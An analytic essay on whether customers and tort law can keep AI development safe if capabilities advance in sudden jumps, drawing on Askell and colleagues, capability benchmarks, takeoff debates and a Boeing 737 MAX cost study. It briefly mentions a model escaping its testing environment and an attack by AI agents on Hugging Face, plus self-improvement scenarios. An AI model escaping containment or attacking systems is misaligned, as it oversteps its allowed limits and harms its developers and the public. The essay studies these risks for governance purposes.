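# Whether markets and liability law can make AI development safe if capabilities advance in sudden jumps

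## The argument and the terms it uses

In most industries, companies have reasons besides conscience to make their products safe. Customers stop buying products that hurt people, courts order companies to pay for the harm they cause, and regulators set standards that every seller must meet. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same pressures. A central question of AI governance is how far governments can rely on customers and courts to keep AI safe, and how much they must require before a company releases a system.

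Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave a reason to expect little from customers and courts. All three worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Most of their paper concerns cooperation between rival developers, but one short passage deals with the pace of progress. If AI progress is discontinuous, they argue, market forces and liability law may do little to encourage safe development. Discontinuous progress means a single advance that lifts capability far above what past progress would predict, equal to years of earlier improvement at once. Their reasoning has five steps:

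1. A developer builds a system that represents a sudden leap, worth many years of earlier progress on some relevant measure. The likeliest candidate is a general system, able to learn well across many kinds of task.
2. That developer now has a large lead, because the next best system is years behind. Askell and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a company with a system more than a decade ahead of today's tools for cyber offence and defence.
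3. The lead is valuable even without customers. Its owner could use it to undermine competitors or seize resources, so market feedback (the gain or loss of customers, revenue and investors that follows from how safe a product proves to be) has little influence on the owner.
4. Liability law cannot fill the gap unless three conditions hold: any accident falls short of catastrophe, the law keeps up with the technology, and courts can enforce their judgments against the company.
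5. Ex ante measures, which act before harm, may therefore work better than ex post measures, which act after it. Testing, audits and a power to block a release are ex ante; lost sales and lawsuits are ex post.

Only some of the conditions in step 4 depend on a jump. A large enough catastrophe exceeds what a company can pay, however gradually the technology arrived. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Askell and colleagues note that a company's ability to pay caps what it can expect to lose, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Insurance can raise this cap but not remove it, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private insurance at catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. Whether the law can adapt in time does depend directly on how fast the technology advances. Enforcement could fail because the company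 has no money left, has moved abroad, or has a lead that makes it too powerful for a court to coerce. Only the last of these requires a lead of the kind in step 2.

### How customers make products safer

Suppose a heater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that does $10,000 of damage to its owner, so the expected harm is $10. A buyer who knows this will pay $10 less for it than for a heater that never catches fire. The manufacturer therefore gains by spending up to $10 a unit to remove the fault, even if no court is involved. The legal economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) build on this mechanism in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, arguing that firms often improve safety even without liability because their sales may fall if their products harm consumers.

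Askell and colleagues list the conditions this mechanism needs to work. The company must know how safe its product is. Customers must be able to find out too, either before release or by watching what goes wrong afterwards, and they must prefer safer products and act on that preference. The company also has a reputation to lose only if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, rather than make a single sale. Askell and colleagues also cite evidence that the relationship between safety failures and lost reputation is more complicated than the theory suggests.

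AI makes these conditions harder to meet even without a sudden jump in capabilities. Like an airline passenger who cannot judge the safety of aviation software, a buyer cannot judge the safety of an AI system, because even specialists find it hard to explain what a neural network does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI developers disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify their claims. Waiting to see which systems fail is a reasonable way for customers to choose a heater, but a poor way to choose an AI system if a single failure could be irreversible.

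### What courts add

The heater fire may also spread next door. The neighbour bought nothing, so her expected loss does not lower the price, and a manufacturer interested only in profit will ignore it. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Liability law corrects for this by making the company pay for harm to the neighbour or the pedestrian. If the neighbour's expected loss is also $10, a manufacturer that must pay it has reason to spend up to $20 a unit on prevention.

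Tort law is the body of law that deals with remedies for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives it at least three purposes: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it.

Negligence is liability that arises only if the injurer failed to take reasonable care, as when a driver causes a crash while looking at a phone. The injured person must ordinarily prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service notes that defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. A sudden jump in capability would make it harder to prove that an AI developer could have anticipated the injury, since the developer could reply that no earlier system had behaved that way.

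Strict liability means liability for harm caused, whether or not the injurer took reasonable care. If a new kettle has faulty wiring and burns the person who bought it, the shop that sold it may owe damages even if its staff were careful. American law applies strict liability to the sale of defective products and, under the rule reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that the product rule cannot cover some harms from a developer's internal use of a model, such as damage by a model that escapes its testing environment. Negligence law can cover these harms.

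Compensatory damages pay a victim for the harm they suffered, while punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish or deter. A man who punches a stranger may have to pay the stranger's dental bill as compensation, and if the court finds his conduct bad enough, it may also order him to pay punitive damages. The U.S. Constitution limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages to plaintiffs whose compensation was $1 million.

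Legal scholars disagree about how much liability adds to the pressure customers already put on firms. Polinsky and Shavell think that it often adds little for widely sold products and is expensive, since moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticised their article, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. Even on the sceptical view, liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. A developer with a huge lead and no need of customers seems to be such a case. But if Askell and colleagues are right, the jump that frees the developer from its customers may also put it beyond the reach of the courts.

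The two pressures also depend on each other. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work that found the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court. A lawsuit exposes internal documents, and customers and investors react to them. If a developer no longer depends on customers and investors, a lawsuit also loses much of this deterrent effect, even when the developer can pay the damages and the court can collect them.

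### Jumps and fast curves

Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. Suppose the best AI system's score on some test has risen by 10 points a year. If it then rises by 60 in one year, that is six years of progress at the old rate, and nobody extending the earlier trend would have predicted it. Now suppose instead that the yearly gains are 10, 20, 40 and 80. The fourth gain is larger than the jump of 60, but an observer could have predicted it because the gains double each year. This is rapid continuous progress, meaning fast improvement that follows a predictable curve without a single large jump. Askell and colleagues warn against confusing it with discontinuous progress.

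In a footnote they add that their conclusion may also hold if progress is rapid but continuous. Even if no company gains a profound advantage over the others, they write, mechanisms such as regulation and liability could be too slow to catch up with the technology. This supports only their worry about slow law, since the company that no longer needs customers may never appear. The footnote also includes regulation among the mechanisms that could be too slow, and safety rules that a legislature has yet to write are no help either. The case for distrusting lawsuits under rapid continuous progress is therefore stronger than the case for trusting government rules in their place.

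A company can gain a large lead even if capabilities advance smoothly. Suppose two companies' systems double in capability every year, and one company is a year behind the other. When the leader is at 8, its rival is at 4; three years later they are at 64 and 32. The delay is still one year, but the gap has grown from 4 to 32. Askell and colleagues expect gaps to widen in roughly this way if development is extremely rapid, and they allow that a company might gain a decisive advantage without any discontinuity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Askell and colleagues' argument requires only a smaller lead, one big enough to be worth having for its own sake.

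### A game played once

The same footnote draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Askell and colleagues write that if progress takes this shape, responsible development may be more like a one-shot game than an iterated one. "This shape" could refer to a jump or to a fast curve, and the reasoning is clearest for a jump.

In their model each of two companies either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defects, by letting it drop. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. Let its payoff be a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Cooperation is then the rational choice when

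p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

For example, suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. A company certain that its rival will cooperate defects, because it gets 5 instead of 3. A company certain that its rival will defect also defects, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Both companies end up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Cooperation can become the better choice if the game is repeated, neither company knows which round will be the last, and each responds to a defection by defecting in every later round. Over three rounds, a company that defects at the start gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while steady cooperation gets it 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A company that has jumped years ahead has much less to fear from later rounds, because its rivals are too far behind to punish it. Customers hold a seller to account in a similar way, by coming back or staying away, which also depends on there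 being future purchases.

The remark creates a difficulty for step 5. Askell and colleagues give two examples of ex ante measures, industry self-regulation and international oversight, but self-regulation is itself a form of cooperation between rivals. If a jump turns development into a game played once, rivals have less incentive to keep a voluntary promise just when everyone else is relying on it. The paper compares nuclear power with the chemical industry and finds that the nuclear operators' own inspection body has the better reputation, possibly because it works with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. Ex ante measures backed by an outside authority fit the argument better than promises do.

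### How far the claim goes

The argument is conditional, and Askell and colleagues do not predict a jump. They describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first gives a company at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge that late entrants to a market sometimes do better than pioneers. They call the case for a definitive end to the race speculative. Development may instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, in which case the leader will need revenue, and probably customers, to keep competing.

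They also treat companies as caring only about profit, though they say they don't find this plausible. They use the assumption as a worst case, since other motives will mostly push towards responsible development. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

Some of the paper's own observations count against a bleak reading of steps 2 and 3. A company that could shut out all competitors would have weaker market incentives for safety, though it would still have some. A larger lead over the second-place company would also give it more time and less reason to trade safety for speed. A jump could therefore weaken both the pressure from customers and the pressure to cut corners, and the paper doesn't show which effect would be larger. I think the answer depends on when the danger arises, because extra time afterward doesn't help if the harm happens while the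 company is still racing to achieve the jump.

Ramakrishnan reaches a conclusion similar to step 5 without assuming a sudden jump, based on how tort law ordinarily works. Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems, which society relies on them to do, and no damages award can properly deter a harm that would bankrupt the company. In 2024 he suggested that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had yet to emerge. He now writes that they are emerging, and wants independent parties to have legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, is more optimistic about liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that it could reduce the danger substantially if legislators or judges made it strict and widened punitive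 damages.

Each step can be checked against events. Measurements of AI capability from 2025 and 2026 bear on step 1, the premise of a jump. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview bears on steps 2 and 3, because its hacking ability was valuable before any customer bought it. For the market feedback in step 3, Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, shows how severely customers can punish a company when they have only one other supplier. The 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, bears on both market feedback and the courts. For step 4, nuclear power is the oldest test of liability for accidents too large to pay for, and Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses to address that weakness. European directives and American lawsuits show how quickly liability law changes. Step 5 can be tested against audits and powers to block a release.

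## Is AI progress discontinuous? The record of 2025 and 2026

Askell and colleagues' argument starts from a jump, which can only be identified by comparison with a trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) describes a way to measure such jumps. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about the future of AI. The researchers pick a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, collect past records, and decide whether those records rose along a straight line or an exponential curve. They extend that trend to the date of the next record and convert any excess into years of progress at the old rate. In their example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old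 rate but took 5, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They call it robust if the earlier records form a clear enough trend for the jump to stand out. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) contained a large, robust jump. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years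 ahead of its trend.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies this history to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The group found no convincing reason to expect a large jump in AI beyond "the extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it called the question open. It had not yet finished the survey and had verified only about five jumps. When the survey was nearly complete, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The base rate the group had used was therefore somewhat too low.

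### Two measures that disagree

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

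OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 162 in April 2026, and the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached 167 in September. That gain of five points in about 19 weeks is in line with the trend. AI Impacts measures from the previous record, which was Claude Fable 5's 162.5 on 9 June. On that basis, GPT-6 Astra came about a month early. Epoch's 90% intervals for recent models are about six points wide, so a month is well within the error.

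The largest jump on the index came two years earlier, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose by about 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini beat that score by 6.6 points in September 2024, only 12 weeks later, which put it about two years ahead of the earlier trend. This falls far short of a moderate discontinuity, and the figure is rough because GPT-4's score has an interval of 121 to 130. The lasting change was in the rate of progress. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Grace found that jumps and changes in rate also occurred together in older technologies. Of her trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided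 with a jump.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, seems more discontinuous. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. The best AI score was 0.50% in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change".

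By AI Impacts' measure, GPT-6 Astra's step is small. From March to late July, the best score rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month. GPT-6 Astra then added 32.5 points in six weeks. That gain would have taken more than four months at the earlier rate, so it came about three months early. The sharpest rise was in July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and it scored 7.8%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 22 points higher, a gain that would have taken about eleven months at the rate up to GPT-5.6 Sol.

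Both calculations assume a straight line, which poorly fits a score that cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians often convert such a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no floor or ceiling. The March score becomes −5.3 and the July score −0.8, a rise of about 1.1 a month. At that pace, the score would reach about 66% six weeks later, in early September. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7%, slightly below the trend.

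The same scores show a three-month jump or none, depending on which curve they are compared with. AI Impacts had this problem with the SS Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper hyperbolic one. The ARC-AGI-3 record also covers only a few months, which is too short for any jump in it to count as robust.

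The test's result also depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, to a mix-up between the two harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison between models therefore requires the same harness. But a developer that triples an existing model's score by changing two settings has made a real and sudden gain in capability,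 which won't appear on a trend line through release dates.

### How smooth progress becomes a leap on one task

Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, giving the expected score for a model at each level of the index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability brings a large gain on the test. The table lists the four models' index values and ARC-AGI-3 scores. Its last column gives the scores predicted for the middle two models by an S-shaped (logistic) curve drawn through the first and last.

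| Model | Release (2026) | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 score | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 0.50% | (fixed) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.16% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 62.7% | (fixed) |

A steady rise of 12 index points is enough to take a model from failing almost all of the test to solving most of it. The curve fits GPT-5.6 Sol well and Claude Opus 5 badly. The two models differ by half a point on the index but by 22 points on the games, so models with similar index scores can also differ substantially in a particular skill.

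Grace describes the same pattern in aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that record-breaking liners averaged a few years later, but it could not fly far enough to cross an ocean. Aircraft became faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range passed the 1,600 miles or so needed for a non-stop flight. The record speed then jumped to about four times that of the best liner, reflecting more than a decade of gains in aircraft speed at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks an observer who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted.

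Cyberattacks have thresholds of this kind. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a model completes each with probability 0.8. It finishes the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its success rate per step rises to 0.95, it finishes about 60% of the time. A tester who scores single steps sees a modest improvement, even though whole attacks succeed more than five times as often.

Individual skills matter more than the average to the argument of Askell and colleagues. A developer that wants to earn money from customers needs a model that is good at many things, so the index is a fair guide to its lead. But one skill, if valuable enough, could let a developer gain from its model without customers. A single skill can also cause harm, and the average is mainly useful for judging when that skill might arrive.

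AI Impacts argues that if crossing a threshold brings a huge reward, developers will spend heavily to cross it, and the cost will absorb much of the gain. Its example is the atomic bomb, which was thousands of times more powerful than TNT by weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. This is a reason to expect smaller windfalls for the winner, but the high cost does little to protect the people in danger, because the expense of the first atomic bombs did not make them less destructive.

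### Longer tasks and cyberattacks

ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at closed games, which gives no one power over other people. Two other series measure abilities closer to the ones that matter here. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

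METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months per doubling. All these estimates imply a large acceleration, in the form of a change of rate like the one on Epoch's index. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than double the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released ten weeks earlier. That is about a month ahead of the 89-day doubling trend.

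This series has become less useful as horizons have lengthened. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and considers any measurement above that length unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. With its current tests, METR could not distinguish a model with a one-month horizon from one with a three-day horizon.

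The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models had done better on its cyber tasks than its earlier trends predicted. Of the evidence from 2026, this bears most directly on the company that Askell and colleagues imagine, which is more than a decade ahead in cyber offence and defence. But the trend doubles every few months, so even a model that beats it by a wide margin arrives only months early.

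The pattern continued in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% about two months earlier. On a coding benchmark, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 5.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. One score more than doubled while the others rose by ordinary amounts, though the companies supplied many of these figures themselves.

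### The dispute over a future jump

People on all sides of the long debate over sudden AI progress accept that smooth progress in the past does not rule out a future jump. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, gave human evolution as one reason to expect a jump. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have built rockets. If a modest biological change had such large effects, a modest improvement in an AI system might too, especially if the system could then improve itself.

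Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because evolution was not selecting their ancestors for it. But AI developers, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful at every stage. He therefore expects that before someone builds an AI with an extraordinary ability, someone else will have built a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy. AI Impacts makes the same point about evolution.

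Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast. By his definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times any rate the world economy has sustained.

In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano tested their views by forecasting when an AI would perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that this would happen by 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by about two to one. It is also stronger evidence of faster progress than Christiano expected than of a sudden jump.

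Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), concerns feedback. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence I improves as

dI/dt = O / R,

where O is the effort and skill applied to improving it and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the problem resists. While people do the work, O grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, O grows with I. If O = cI and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also falls in proportion as I rises, so that R = k/I, then dI/dt = (c/k)·I². Starting from I₀, the solution is

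I(t) = I₀ / (1 − (c/k)·I₀·t),

which becomes infinite at t = k/(c·I₀). No real system reaches infinity, but the equation shows how a curve without any break could become too steep for anyone to respond to.

The dispute is therefore largely about R. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate events. British warship sizes followed a hyperbolic curve of this kind, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, built about a decade before that date, lost money for years, and on many measures no larger ship was built for forty years. Demand and docks limited the size of ships. Software has different limits, such as computing power and the time experiments take, and nobody has measured how much these will slow an AI that improves its own successors.

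In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. That would not require a sudden jump in capabilities. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, was 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will pass 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, near the end of 2027. This calculation generously assumes that METR's mostly software-based tasks stand in for research and that completing a project half the time counts as automating it.

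Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a fast takeoff. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because their owners had to reorganise them around it. Turning better models into better products takes time, and organisations take longer still to adopt those products, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power. A very able model gives its owner little control over the world until people connect it to important systems, and at that point customers, regulators and courts can all influence how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour ordinary remedies, such as sector-by-sector regulation and stronger defences, over measures designed for a single runaway system.

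If they are right, step 3 of Askell and colleagues' argument fails even when step 1 holds, because a developer far ahead in capability would still need customers before it could benefit from its lead. Their reasoning is strongest for uses such as medicine and law, where a hospital or a firm has to choose to adopt the technology. It is weaker for hacking, because an intruder does not need the target to adopt anything, and for internal use, because a developer can use a model in its own work on the day it is finished, before or without selling it. The November estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, which thezvi attributes to METR in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is about internal use.

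### What a short record can rule out

By AI Impacts' measure, none of these series contains a ten-year discontinuity. The largest jump, from o1-mini, was worth about two years of progress. The public record shows rapid, continuous progress, with two changes of pace since 2023 and sharp thresholds on single tasks, but no leap worth many years. Of the worries Askell and colleagues raise, this record supports the one about the law adapting too slowly.

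The evidence is much weaker as a guide to the future. In the AI Impacts survey, the average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. AI went three and a half years without one, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which is to be expected at that rate. But even if AI were a hundred times more prone to jumps, averaging one every ten years, the chance of seeing none in that period would be about 70%.

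Public scores also cover mainly models that developers have released or shown to outside testers. The METR estimate was for an internal Anthropic model more advanced than the released Mythos 5.2. If a company makes a leap and keeps it private, Epoch's index and ARC Prize's leaderboard will show it only after the company has had time to use it.

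## Boeing's 737 MAX: market punishment with two suppliers

Boeing's published accounts can be used to measure how strongly customers can press a company that needs them, in a market with few alternatives. That measure is a useful baseline for asking what happens when an AI developer no longer needs customers. In its annual report for 2020, Boeing describes itself as one of the two major manufacturers of airliners with 100 or more seats. The other is Airbus.

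Airlines began flying the 737 MAX in 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. MCAS, an automated flight-control system that Boeing had added to the MAX, contributed to both crashes. China's aviation authority grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after Boeing had revised the software and pilot training, but China kept its ban until January 2023. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded aircraft of that design for 20 days.

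Regulators could have grounded the MAX in the more than four months between the two crashes, but they let it keep flying, and the market did not stop it either. Boeing delivered 57 MAXs in 2019, all in the roughly ten weeks before the grounding. That is about 5.5 a week, slightly above the 2018 average of 4.9. Airlines had signed for these aircraft years earlier, so deliveries would have been slow to react in any case, but the airlines also lacked information they needed. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* (Levin, 2021) reports that US prosecutors charged Boeing with defrauding the government by concealing information about the aircraft. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the lawyer for the victims' families argues that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, better pilot training would have prevented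 both crashes.

### What each channel cost Boeing

The table separates the main costs by what triggered them.

| Cost | Size | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of all 737 models | 580 in 2018, 127 in 2019, 43 in 2020 | Grounding, then also the pandemic |
| Compensation to airlines, 2019–2020 | $8.76 billion | Grounding |
| Abnormal production costs, 2020 | $2.57 billion | Grounding |
| Net MAX orders | −136 in 2019, −529 in 2020 | Customers leaving, then also the pandemic |
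| 2021 criminal settlement, new money | $0.74 billion | Criminal law |
| 2025 criminal settlement | $1.14 billion | Criminal law |
| Three jury awards, 2025–2026 | $0.11 billion | Civil liability |
| Compensation to airlines, 2024 | $0.44 billion | Door-plug accident and second grounding |

Most of Boeing's identifiable costs came from the first grounding. Boeing had to compensate airlines that could not fly their aircraft or receive the ones they had ordered. It also had "abnormal production costs" from paying for a production line that stood idle or ran far below its normal rate. Together these came to $11.3 billion by the end of 2020.

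The cost of the lost deliveries is harder to estimate. Boeing's revenue from commercial aircraft fell by $25.2 billion in 2019, before the pandemic. About a third of the drop was the compensation to airlines, which Boeing subtracts from revenue, and most of the rest came from aircraft it could not deliver. Much of the revenue from those aircraft was delayed rather than lost, because Boeing still had about 425 undelivered MAXs at the end of 2020.

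Few customers left in the first year. Airlines cancelled 183 MAX orders in 2019 and placed 47 new ones. Boeing (2020) reported orders for 30 MAXs at that year's Dubai Air Show, while the plane was grounded worldwide. Boeing ended 2019 with more than 5,400 airliners of all types on order.

Boeing's large order losses came in 2020, when the pandemic had emptied the world's aircraft and airlines wanted fewer planes from any manufacturer. The trade publication AirInsight links the shrinking order book to the MAX crisis and to customers' ability to cancel their orders. Many of Boeing's contracts let an airline reject an aircraft that arrives much too late, and the grounding made hundreds of them late. Customers who left were therefore often able to do so because regulators, including the FAA, had grounded the MAX.

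Boeing soon won back the customers it had lost or found others. Between 2021 and 2023 it took net orders for 1,819 MAXs, almost three times the 665 orders it had lost.

Liability is the least visible channel. The 2021 settlement was reported as $2.5 billion. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski) divides this into a $243.6 million fine, a $500 million fund for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines. Boeing took a new charge of only $743.6 million, which equals the fine plus the fund. It had evidently already set aside the airlines' share, so adding the full $2.5 billion to the other costs would count that share twice.

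The 2025 settlement required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the families and spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). In September 2025 the FAA also proposed a $3.1 million fine for a series of safety violations, some connected with the door plug.

Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits confidentially. Swissinfo's *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen* lists the three cases that juries have decided, with awards of $28.45 million, $49.5 million and $29 million. If every victim's family had received the average of these awards, the total would be $12.3 billion, more than the airlines' compensation and the production costs combined. The true total is probably far lower, because these families held out for a trial. Still,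 outsiders can't be certain that the courts cost Boeing less than the regulators did. The courts were also slower, as the first of these trials took place in November 2025, more than six years after the crash.

Adding a fall in Boeing's market value to the costs in the table would count them twice, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to lose through all of these channels. The pandemic also makes it hard to say how much of any fall after early 2020 was due to the MAX. Some shareholders have sued Boeing for allegedly concealing the safety problems, but Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court reversed the ruling that let them sue as a group.

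### Why airlines stayed

An airline that gave up on the MAX had one realistic alternative, the Airbus A320 family, and Airbus had already sold several years of production. If a manufacturer has 6,000 orders and builds 600 aircraft a year, a new customer waits ten years and must meanwhile keep flying older aircraft that burn more fuel. Leaving Boeing also meant giving up a place in Boeing's queue. A year after the door-plug failure, Boeing's *2024 annual report* described the MAX as "sold out through the end of the decade".

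Pilot training made switching harder still. Pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft, and a 737 pilot needs substantial retraining before flying an A320. Mechanics need new training too, and the airline has to stock a second set of spare parts. An airline that flies one type can put any of its pilots on any of its aircraft, and Southwest, one of the largest MAX operators, flies only 737s.

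Boeing had marketed the MAX as an update to the 737 that would require little extra pilot training (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). A full account of MCAS might have led regulators to require more training, so the similarity that tied airlines to Boeing also gave the company a commercial reason to play down the new system.

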